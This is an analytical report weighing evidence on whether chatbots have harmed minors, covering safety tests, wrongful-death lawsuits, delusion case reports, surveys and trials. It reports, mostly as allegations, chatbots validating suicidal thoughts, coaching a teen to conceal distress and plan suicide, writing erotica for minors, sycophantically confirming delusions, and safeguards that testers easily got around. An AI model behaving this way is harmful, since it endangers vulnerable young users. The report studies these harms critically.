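| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | ChatGPT | 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, before and after the teen mode | No resource in 23% of replies before, 26% after |
| CCDH, in Newsroom America, November 2026 | ChatGPT | Simulated children | 41% of replies harmful, 82% with simple ways around safeguards |

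### What a short test can show

Two people testing My AI in March 2023 found several bad replies in a short time, which suggested that these were fairly common on the subjects they raised. The tests did not measure how often teenagers would get such replies.

A short test can also miss a failure that a regular user will almost certainly encounter. Suppose one in 100 replies to sensitive messages is bad and each reply is independent of the others. A tester who sends 20 such messages has an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing a bad reply, while a teenager who sends 500 over a year has a 99 percent chance. Real replies are not independent, because one bad reply makes another more likely, but a year of use is still much more likely to produce a bad reply than an afternoon of testing.

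A tester with a new account cannot see problems that develop only over time, such as a chatbot gradually dropping its objections or a teenager beginning to organise the evening around it. Xie and Pentina had described this kind of attachment among adult Replika users in 2022, so there was evidence before My AI launched that short tests would miss something important.

Short tests can also make a product look worse than it is, because safeguards that depend on a user's history may not appear in them. In the institute's test of ChatGPT, more than a dozen new accounts set off no alerts to parents, while accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics set off a few. The later tests improve on those of 2023 by using long conversations and established accounts, but adults or computer programs still play the children. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a language model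 played children aged 7 to 11, and human reviewers judged 70 percent of a sample of its messages clearly childlike.

### Whether failures have become rarer, and the grade

Some failures have become rarer on ChatGPT. It wrote erotica for minors' accounts in April 2025 but refused sexual role play throughout the institute's tests in the summer of 2026. ChatGPT and the other assistants in the November 2025 assessment also got better at answering explicit statements about suicide. These dangers are probably the easiest to train against because their wording is easy to recognise.

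CCDH's overall rate for ChatGPT went from 53 percent in 2025 to 41 percent in 2026, but the later test also covered emotional dependence and alerts to parents, so the two figures can't show whether the rate fell. The institute likewise warns against comparing its 2026 results with Common Sense Media's from 2025. Meta AI, Gemini and the companion apps have no pair of comparable tests that would show a trend. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, which should reduce their exposure to its characters whether or not the replies have improved.

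The content claim easily holds under the lenient reading, which required only that testers posing as minors get dangerous or sexual replies from one major product after 2023. The strict reading required that several major products keep failing after their makers announced fixes, and that real minors receive the replies. Character.AI failed after it introduced its model for teenagers, and ChatGPT failed after OpenAI introduced several rounds of protections. Meta AI helped with simulated plans for violence in late 2025, after Meta had announced updates to protect teenagers.

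The evidence about real minors is thinner. It consists mainly of Meta's own count and of chat excerpts that families have filed in court. OpenAI has said that the excerpts in one such case need more context, but it didn't call them false. Together these are enough to meet the strict reading, so the grade is **borne out**. The claim didn't cover how common such replies would be, and the tests can't show this because the testers chose the subjects. Companies could measure it from their own records, as Meta did for sexual content, but outsiders would need access to those records to check the result.

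## Deaths and serious injuries linked to chatbots

After the Belgian man's death in 2023, Marcus predicted that more such incidents would follow, perhaps hundreds or thousands. His claim about scale holds on the strict reading if at least 200 further deaths meet the same standard, and on the lenient reading if two do. By early December 2026, relatives, lawyers or police had publicly linked about 20 further deaths of chatbot users to their conversations with chatbots. Five of the dead were minors, and no court had decided whether a chatbot caused any of those five deaths.

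### What counts as evidence in a case

News stories about these deaths tend to mix documented facts, such as dates and saved conversations, with allegations from a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. A careful reader separates the two, then looks for the company's response and any finding by a court or coroner.

Saved conversations are usually the best evidence, but each side chooses which parts to quote. They show what the chatbot wrote and when, though not what would have happened without it. A complaint gives only the account of the plaintiffs, who want to win. A judge deciding whether a lawsuit can go ahead generally assumes that the allegations are true, so neither that decision nor a settlement is a finding that they are. Coroners normally rule on how a person died, so they may not examine the chatbot's part in the death.

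Reporters often have little evidence beyond what the family provides. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles whose evidence could be classified, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. Four of the 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

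### Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, about 14 months after Character.AI opened to the public. She had talked extensively with several of its characters and confided suicidal thoughts mainly to one called Hero, modelled on a video game character. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot deepened her distress and replaced support from real people, according to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study that built test scenarios from real cases. They also allege that other characters had sexually explicit conversations with her and often started them.

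The conversations record what Juliana confided in Hero and how it replied, but it is harder to show that Hero deepened her distress, because a girl who is getting worse for other reasons may also spend more time confiding.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, withdrawn from other people, and told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. She also accused the company of marketing an untested product to children without adequate safeguards.

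Character.AI said it took safety seriously, and in the month Garcia sued, it announced better detection of messages about self-harm and a more restricted model for minors. It also unsuccessfully asked the court to dismiss her case. In January 2026 the company settled with families in four states, including Florida and Colorado. The settlements did not establish what caused the deaths.

### Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey

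Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, used ChatGPT for about seven months before he died by suicide. His parents' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), gives the date of his death as 11 April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot made him psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The flags suggest that the company's software had detected the danger. The count of ChatGPT's mentions is harder to interpret, since a chatbot also mentions suicide when it refers someone to a suicide hotline.

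OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was to blame. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that he had misused the product. ChatGPT may have both referred him to help and given harmful replies, because OpenAI has conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Adam's history makes it less likely that ChatGPT was the only cause, but the chatbot may still have made matters worse, and the safeguards should protect users with such a history.

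Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old American, died by suicide in June 2025. His case was the only one involving a minor among seven lawsuits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI on 6 November. Four of the seven were over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. According to his family's complaint, Amaurie began using ChatGPT for help, and it then gave him information that endangered him.

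### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) says he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophical mentor and led him to believe that life was suffering. According to the complaint, he told ChatGPT in late March that he was having suicidal thoughts, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

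His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, according to a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026). If so, his case differs from Adam Raine's in an important way. However, this is one side's account, and families and police can miss a teenager's distress.

A central dispute is likely to be who led the conversations. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Mathias's father said that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count shows how much the conversations covered the subject, but the complete logs, in order, would show whether ChatGPT introduced the darker ideas unprompted, as the complaint alleges, or responded to a boy already drawn to them.

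OpenAI generally responds that it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, including those that emerge over time, to refuse harmful requests and to refer users to help. In the lawsuits grouped before a San Francisco judge, it also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter law on defective products. By the time Mathias died, OpenAI had introduced parental controls and begun to estimate users' ages, so the case may also test whether those measures applied to him.

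### A complaint against Google

In early November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma, sued Google over a crisis that she survived. *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP carried by The New Indian Express, says her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app on its laptops but not Google's search engine, which includes a conversational feature called AI Mode.

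*Emma v. Google* (EdTech Law Center, 2026), a summary by Emma's lawyers, says she began using Google's AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. The lawyers allege that the chatbot, which runs on the Gemini model, told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. According to the complaint, she had no history of mental illness. On 17 March her school's monitoring software flagged a document she wrote, and the school told her parents, who intervened.

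Google said it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around them. The alert is useful evidence that Emma was in danger because it came from a separate program at the time, but determining what part the chatbot played would require her conversations.

### How long a death takes to come to light

Lawsuits first publicly linked all five minors' deaths to chatbots. The table shows how long after each death this happened.

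| Young user | Age | Product | Died | First public link | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta | 13 | Character.AI | November 2023 | September 2025 | About 22 months |
| Sewell Setzer | 14 | Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | About 8 months |
| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4½ months |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | ChatGPT | June 2025 | November 2025 | About 5 months |
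| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | April 2026 | October 2026 | Just under 6 months |

If someone had predicted in early 2023 that a minor's death that year would be tied to a chatbot, a grader checking at the end of December would have marked the prediction as false, even though Juliana had already died. The error would have gone uncorrected until September 2025.

Part of the delay comes from how relatives find out. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was confiding in ChatGPT. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, an NPR report, describes how the friend found the conversations months later after asking to see Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue, so a count based only on court filings would leave her out. Lebanese police examined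 Mathias Habib's devices, and his family says it heard nothing for three months.

The median delay in the table is about six months, so most deaths since June 2026 have probably not become public yet. The true delay may be longer, because the table can include only those 2026 deaths that were reported quickly. A death from 2026 that takes as long to emerge as Juliana's did will not become public until late 2027 or 2028.

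### Counting the cases

The next table counts user deaths that relatives, lawyers or police had publicly tied to a chatbot by early December 2026, sorted by year of death. It draws on court filings and news reports. Most of the deaths were suicides, but the adults who died include a man shot by police, another who died of an overdose and a woman who died of a seizure after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice on her medication. The last two columns come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), for which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched two public registers for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They compared only 2024 and 2025.

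| Year | Minors who died | Adults who died | AI Incident Database entries | OECD monitor entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 77 |
| 2026, to early December | 1 | 3 | – | – |

One of these 21 deaths, the Belgian man's, can't count towards the scale claim, which leaves 20. Two of the 20 are doubtful, because Indian police said only that two young women had looked up information on ChatGPT. But the count is probably incomplete, because the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms reported in the news, lists two suicides under 2024 where this count has one.

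The registers' totals do not show how many people were injured. Only six of the database's 12 entries for 2025 were about individuals who had died, harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests, and the other three each covered a large number of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. A report of "thousands of incidents" could therefore be based on just these 12 entries, most of which did not involve a death.

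The sharp rise in 2025 is also ambiguous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count rises when a product becomes more dangerous, when more people use it, or when people become more likely to report harm. All three could have contributed. After Raine's lawsuit made headlines in August 2025, other families had a reason to look through old conversations.

Non-fatal injuries are much harder to count than deaths, especially among minors. In Chung and colleagues' review, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. This probably reflects what newspapers choose to cover, since non-fatal injuries linked to chatbots are unlikely to be that rare among teenagers. Emma's case became public only because her parents sued. The study of real cases lists a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot told a teenager it was "reasonable" to kill parents who limited screen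 time. Nobody had reported a killing in that case.

### Whether the total could reach hundreds

A broader count could include people killed by chatbot users. The largest such case is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, which left eight people dead. Families sued OpenAI in April, alleging that the company failed to tell police about the attacker's conversations after flagging the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Further lawsuits in September alleged that executives responsible for public relations had overruled the safety team. OpenAI disputed those claims about its decision-making (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026), but it has acknowledged that it did not alert the police.

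Counting deaths like these would roughly double the total, to about 40. But Marcus made his prediction about a man who had confided in a chatbot and then died, and killings of other people are a different kind of incident.

Adding lawsuits missing from the count would not bring it to 200 either. A San Francisco judge was handling 13 lawsuits against OpenAI together in February 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December, the judge was handling 33. Some of them are from people who survived. Even if all 33 were about deaths missing from the table, the total would be 54.

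In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.35 million people, using NPR's figure of 900 million weekly users.

This figure shows that ChatGPT regularly talks to a very large number of people in danger, which supports Marcus's argument that the scale of use matters. It doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped, and it doesn't separate minors from adults. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be suicidal for many weeks. The figure is also sensitive to small errors. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes would account for two thirds of the 0.15 percent.

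At the base rate used earlier for Chai's users, about 90,000 of those 900 million people would die by suicide each year anyway. Several hundred more or fewer deaths would change that number by less than 1 percent, which is too little to see in national statistics. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that the real-world effect on young people's suicide risk is still unknown.

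Surveys of teenagers suggest that non-fatal incidents could be common. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The same share of all American teenagers would be millions of people. But nobody checked the answers against the conversations, and teenagers might count anything from a clumsy reply to an explicit suggestion as encouragement.

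The scale claim is therefore **partly borne out**. More deaths followed, easily enough to satisfy the lenient reading, but the publicly reported total is about a tenth of what the strict reading requires. Unreported deaths might close that gap, but they can't count until someone reports them, because the claim requires a public link. Marcus himself later wrote of "several reports" of deaths and at least eight wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI, far fewer than hundreds.

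### Is it a moral panic?

Some commentators think the lawsuits blame chatbots for problems that teenagers already had. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by the philosophers Voinea, Register and colleagues, quotes a New York Times summary of this view, which holds that the accusations are "a moral panic based on shaky evidence, a lawyer-led cash grab" or a way to blame technology companies for young people's mental health problems in general.

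This argument has some merit. So many distressed teenagers use chatbots that some who die by suicide will leave behind conversations about it, even if the chatbot made no difference. Lawyers also influence which cases become public. The EdTech Law Center's page about Emma invites other parents to fill in a form if a school computer has hurt their child. News coverage can exaggerate the danger too. Chung and colleagues classified 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist.

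Voinea and colleagues reply by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. They accept that people play along with a chatbot much as they do with a fictional character, knowing it isn't real. Fiction can still move people to act, and Voinea and colleagues too cite the suicides linked to Goethe's novel. Unlike Goethe, who could not watch each reader or change the book after they had it, a chatbot company can monitor conversations, add restrictions and update the product after release. They argue that the company is therefore morally responsible when use of its chatbot leads to foreseeable harm, even if it can't control every reply.

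This answers the reader who asked Marcus what a chatbot had done that Goethe had not. It doesn't answer the complaint about shaky evidence, because it starts from cases in which the chatbot did lead to harm. The conversations themselves are more useful for answering that complaint. Base rates can explain why a suicidal teenager's phone contains chats with ChatGPT, but not why a chatbot would encourage the teenager to keep a plan secret, if the logs confirm that it did. Such a reply would be a serious failure whether or not it changed what happened next. The moral panic argument is therefore a good reason to doubt claims about how many deaths chatbots have caused, but not to dismiss an individual case without reading the logs.

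### Delusions and Østergaard's warning

Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, but he had to invent his examples. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) has since analysed 185 real reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected and half from relatives, partners or others who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Four reports described a suicide.

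The delusions resemble those in his invented cases, which involved imagined spying and a plan to save the planet. Of the 102 accounts with delusions, 35 involved persecution and 58 involved grandiose beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious, which fits his idea that a machine that seems alive makes it harder for users to keep track of what is real. In 50 accounts the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the false belief, which he thought was the most dangerous behaviour.

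It is less clear whether he was right about who was at risk. Only 11 of the 185 accounts mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, though people can be prone to psychosis without being diagnosed. Some cases fit his warning closely. The study that built scenarios from real cases includes a woman whose schizophrenia was under control until she relied on an AI that told her the diagnosis was wrong.

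Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. The timing suggests these changes may have contributed, but OpenAI soon withdrew the update, so it can't account for six months of cases by itself. Growing use could have produced the same pattern.

Nobody verified the accounts, and people came forward because they believed a chatbot had done harm. The clinicians also agreed only moderately about which accounts described delusions. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), which Østergaard co-wrote, says that many clinicians now see a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. That is consistent with his forecast, but a person who is becoming psychotic may also start talking to a chatbot at all hours. His forecast is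 **partly borne out**. The cases he described have appeared, but the evidence doesn't yet show how often chatbots trigger delusions and how often they only supply the content.

Minors make up a small part of this evidence. The median age in Morrin and colleagues' sample was 35, and 13 of the 185 accounts, or 7 percent, were about someone under 18. That count includes all kinds of harm, so the number with delusions may be lower. Twelve of the 13 accounts came from the young people themselves and one from somebody else, which could mean that parents seldom notice such problems or that few parents had heard of the support group.

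## Whether confiding in chatbots worsened or improved young people's mental health

One early prediction was that confiding in chatbots would foster dependence and worsen young people's mental health. Another was that chatbots would relieve loneliness or distress. These could both be right, because a chatbot might comfort one teenager and harm another, or comfort a teenager at first and leave them lonelier a year later. The same studies are relevant to both predictions. Records of a single case can show that a chatbot gave a teenager terrible replies, but not whether the millions of others who confide in chatbots are, on average, getting better or worse.

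### Distress among those who confide

The simplest studies use a single survey to measure young people's chatbot use and mental health. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes one of the largest, which covered 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21 percent had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. Of these students, 57.7 percent met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2 percent of the others. The students who had asked a chatbot for this help also felt lonelier and less sure that they mattered to other people.

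The Jed Foundation found the same pattern in American schools. Students who used AI for emotional support, advice on problems or companionship tended to be lonelier, to have poorer mental health, and to have had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The same was true of students who used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, but this is partly because students who are often sad have more chances to use AI while sad.

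In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) analysed the English survey in which only 2.7 percent of students had used AI for mental health support. The students were 14 years old on average, and most went to schools in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Their depression and anxiety were scored on a 25-question scale. The odds of having used AI for support were 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation above the average score, which is roughly the gap between a typical student and one with worse symptoms than five in six classmates. The odds were 1.58 times as high for students who were often lonely, and 1.39 times as high for those who had ever harmed themselves.

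These ratios account for other differences between the students, such as gender, ethnicity and bullying. They may sound larger than they are, since a ratio of 1.46 raises a student's chance of using AI for support from 2.7 percent to only about 3.9 percent.

Older students show a similar pattern. In a survey of 2,020 students at one British university, a quarter had used AI for mental health support in the past six months, but among those with very low wellbeing, more than a third had (University of Bath, *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support*, 2026).

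### Which came first

Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI was contributing to students' distress or distressed students were turning to AI. The second possibility, called reverse causation, applies to all these surveys.

Reverse causation could easily explain the Ontario figures. They imply that about 35 percent of students with serious emotional problems had confided in AI, compared with about 14 percent of other students. If troubled students seek out chatbots two and a half times as often, the whole gap would appear even if the conversations had no effect on anyone's mental health.

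There is good evidence that troubled young people seek out chatbots. In a survey of 13- to 24-year-olds by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, 65 percent of those who had used AI for their mental health said they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely as others to have used AI this way. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of chatbots that talk like a friend, found that they appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

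A third factor, such as emotional abuse, could also cause both the distress and the chatbot use. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more emotionally dependent on AI. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) found that among 404 regular users of companion chatbots, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but personality and social network size were among the factors that mattered.

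Researchers can adjust for some of these differences statistically. In Ontario, students who confided in AI were almost twice as likely as other students to have serious emotional problems. After the team adjusted for demographics, loneliness, the sense of mattering and use of AI for schoolwork, they were 26 percent more likely. The remaining gap could come from something the survey did not ask about, such as abuse or a recent bereavement. But if confiding in AI makes students lonelier, and loneliness then makes them ill, adjusting for loneliness hides part of the harm that chatbots did.

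Reverse causation doesn't rule out harm from chatbots either. A boy may turn to ChatGPT because he is depressed and then become more depressed because of what it tells him.

### What young people say helped

Users' own opinions are mostly favourable. Of the English students who had used AI for mental health support and rated it, 55.9 percent called it helpful, 12.8 percent unhelpful and 31.4 percent neither. Okechukwu and colleagues note that in American surveys, around nine in ten young users found the advice at least somewhat helpful. The answer options may explain part of the difference, because an American who found the advice slightly useful could choose "somewhat helpful", while an English student who felt the same may have chosen "neither".

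Such ratings can't show that the chatbot improved anyone's mental health. Someone who confides at a bad moment will often feel better by the next day anyway. A sycophantic chatbot could also get a high rating for agreeing with a teenager's least charitable interpretation of a quarrel.

In England, 63.2 percent of those who had used AI would have liked more support, though 92.1 percent had already received some from another source, including friends, family, school, websites and health services. The Jed Foundation reports that in the Surgo Health survey, short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or bad experiences were more common when AI took the place of care. That could mean AI is a poor substitute, or that young people who can't get care have worse problems to begin with.

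### Following the same people over time

A stronger design is to survey the same people at least twice. Researchers can then check whether confiders got worse compared with people who were equally distressed at the start. This deals with much of the reverse causation problem, because distress in the spring can't result from conversations the following autumn. But the comparison can still mislead if something between the surveys, such as a breakup, both leaves a girl depressed and sends her to a chatbot.

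Very few such studies have followed minors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, the September 2026 review, describes one from China. Adolescents who were more anxious or depressed became more dependent on AI later, partly because they used it to escape their feelings or to find connection. Those who were more dependent on AI did not later become more anxious or depressed, which supports reverse causation. But the study measured dependence, which is narrower than confiding, so it doesn't show what happens to teenagers who confide in chatbots without becoming dependent.

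American evidence may point the other way. In February 2026, Contemporary Pediatrics reported that Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, was calling for studies that follow young people over time to find out whether AI use or poor mental health comes first. By late October, she and her colleagues were about to publish a study of middle schoolers in one state, and she told NPR that preliminary data suggested the link might run in both directions. Children with worse mental health were seeking out AI, she said, and using it "may be exacerbating" their problems. Maheux is cautious, and this is the most direct support for the claim that chatbots harm wellbeing from anyone studying children of that age. But the results were still unpublished when she spoke, and she left open the possibility that most of the link comes from children with worse mental health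 seeking out AI.

Research on adults is more extensive, but its results are mixed. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, Folk and Dunn concluded that chatbots may worsen loneliness over time, but urged caution because the analyses were exploratory.

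Character.AI users are the closest adult equivalent to the teenagers in the early warnings. An earlier survey of these users linked confiding in the chatbots to lower wellbeing. This was surprising because confiding in people tends to improve wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. Yutong Zhang, one of the researchers, called AI companionship a "social snack" that eases loneliness without providing what a person needs.

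Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the end. There was only a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at the end had lower wellbeing. Through this link, use one standard deviation above average at the start predicted wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower at the end. On a question such as "I am satisfied with my life", that would be about a twentieth of a point, too little for anyone to notice.

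The study also tested a version of Greenfield and Bhavnani's 2023 prediction that time with AI would replace time with other people. People who engaged more with the chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with wellbeing. The same results would appear if unhappiness led people to stay at home and talk to a chatbot. The heaviest users were also less likely to return for the second survey. The team corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the people who left.

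*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found both benefit and harm in the same group. Students who felt supported by a chatbot at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from real people got more of the benefit and less of the harm. Pennebaker had expected isolated people to gain the most from an AI friend, but this result suggests the reverse.

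### Trials

A randomised trial can rule out reverse causation because the researchers assign the chatbot at random. Both groups should then have a similar mix of lonely and contented people, so any clear difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 participants to either chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives, though people who thought of it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. The researchers also checked who had kept up the habit four weeks after the trial. The word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to a summary of the trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

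This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots make the average user dependent, but it provides little evidence about O'Brien's prediction that a minority of lonely teenagers would become obsessed. If a chatbot badly affected one user in 100, a trial with about 90 people chatting would include only about one such user, too few to noticeably change the average. People who chat at a researcher's request may also form weaker attachments than teenagers who choose a character themselves. The September 2026 review cites interview studies in which adolescents and young adults describe distress when they stop using AI, lost sleep, and failed attempts to cut down. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion and therapy chatbots, concludes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups but have not measured how often chatbots cause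 it in the general population.

The most encouraging trials involve chatbots built for therapy. Most of these chatbots deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, the average chatbot user is less depressed than about 66 percent of the comparison group, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The margin of error was wide, from 0.17 to 0.62. Across eight trials that measured anxiety, the effect was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

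In the first trial of Woebot, a typical example, college students used the therapy chatbot for two weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports an effect on depression of about 0.44 standard deviations and no significant difference in anxiety. The comparison group only received information to read, so some of the benefit may have come from having something to do every day and expecting it to work. Two weeks is also too short to show lasting relief.

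Therapy chatbots are also poor evidence about ChatGPT or Character.AI. According to the September 2026 review, clinicians usually help design therapy chatbots, and their makers closely control what they can say. A chatbot that teaches a depressed student to question the thought that nobody likes her might help her, while one that agrees with the thought might harm her. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies, including short-term work by De Freitas and colleagues (2026), suggesting that ordinary companion chatbots can reduce loneliness and help people feel heard.

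Trials with minors are rare. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) describes one that offered a therapy chatbot to depressed young people on psychiatric waiting lists in Japan. The researchers ended the trial early, and it can't show whether the chatbot worked. A good result would have strongly supported the claim that chatbots help young people's mental health, because these patients clearly needed help and had little else available.

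The most informative trial of harm would give suicidal 14-year-olds a chatbot suspected of making them worse, which would be unethical. Researchers could instead offer some existing users an improved version, or help some use the chatbot less, and see whether they did better than the rest.

### What national suicide figures can and cannot show

Chatbots could be doing substantial harm to young people's mental health without it showing up in national statistics.

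Suppose that 2,000 young Americans die by suicide in a year, a round number for illustration only. Suppose also that 13 percent of young people confide in chatbots, close to the 13.1 percent of 12- to 21-year-olds in HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* (2025). If confiding had no effect, and confiders had only an average risk of suicide, then

2,000 × 0.13 = 260

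of those who died would have confided in a chatbot, although chatbots caused none of the deaths.

Young people who confide in chatbots are more distressed than average, so the actual number would be higher. If they had twice the risk of other young people for reasons unrelated to chatbots, they would account for about 460 of the 2,000 deaths. Even a complete count of young people who confided in a chatbot before they died therefore can't show how many deaths chatbots caused.

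Now suppose that confiding raises the risk of suicide by a fifth. Starting again from 260, that adds

260 × 0.2 = 52

deaths a year, or about 50. That would be a terrible toll, and several times the number of minors' deaths that anyone has publicly linked to chatbots in all the years since 2023. But it would raise the national total by only 2.6 percent. Even if nothing about the country changed, chance alone would make the total vary from year to year by roughly its square root, and √2,000 is about 45. An analyst who saw 2,052 deaths instead of 2,000 would have no reason to suspect anything. With the newer figure of 19.2 percent confiding, the extra deaths would come to about 77, which is still less than twice the variation expected from chance.

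Adding up several years of deaths reduces the problem of chance variation but doesn't rule out other causes. Over five years, the example gives about 260 extra deaths, while chance variation in a total of 10,000 is only about 100. The economy, the drug supply, access to guns and the quality of mental health care also change over five years. According to provisional CDC figures, the suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 24 fell by about 9 percent between 2021 and 2022, before most of them could have used ChatGPT. On a yearly total of 2,000, that is a change of 180 deaths, more than three times the yearly effect in the example.

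By the same calculation, if confiding cut the risk by a fifth, it would prevent about 50 deaths a year, which would also be too few to detect in the national figures. A very large effect would be hard to miss. If confiding tripled the risk, for example, there would be 520 extra deaths a year.

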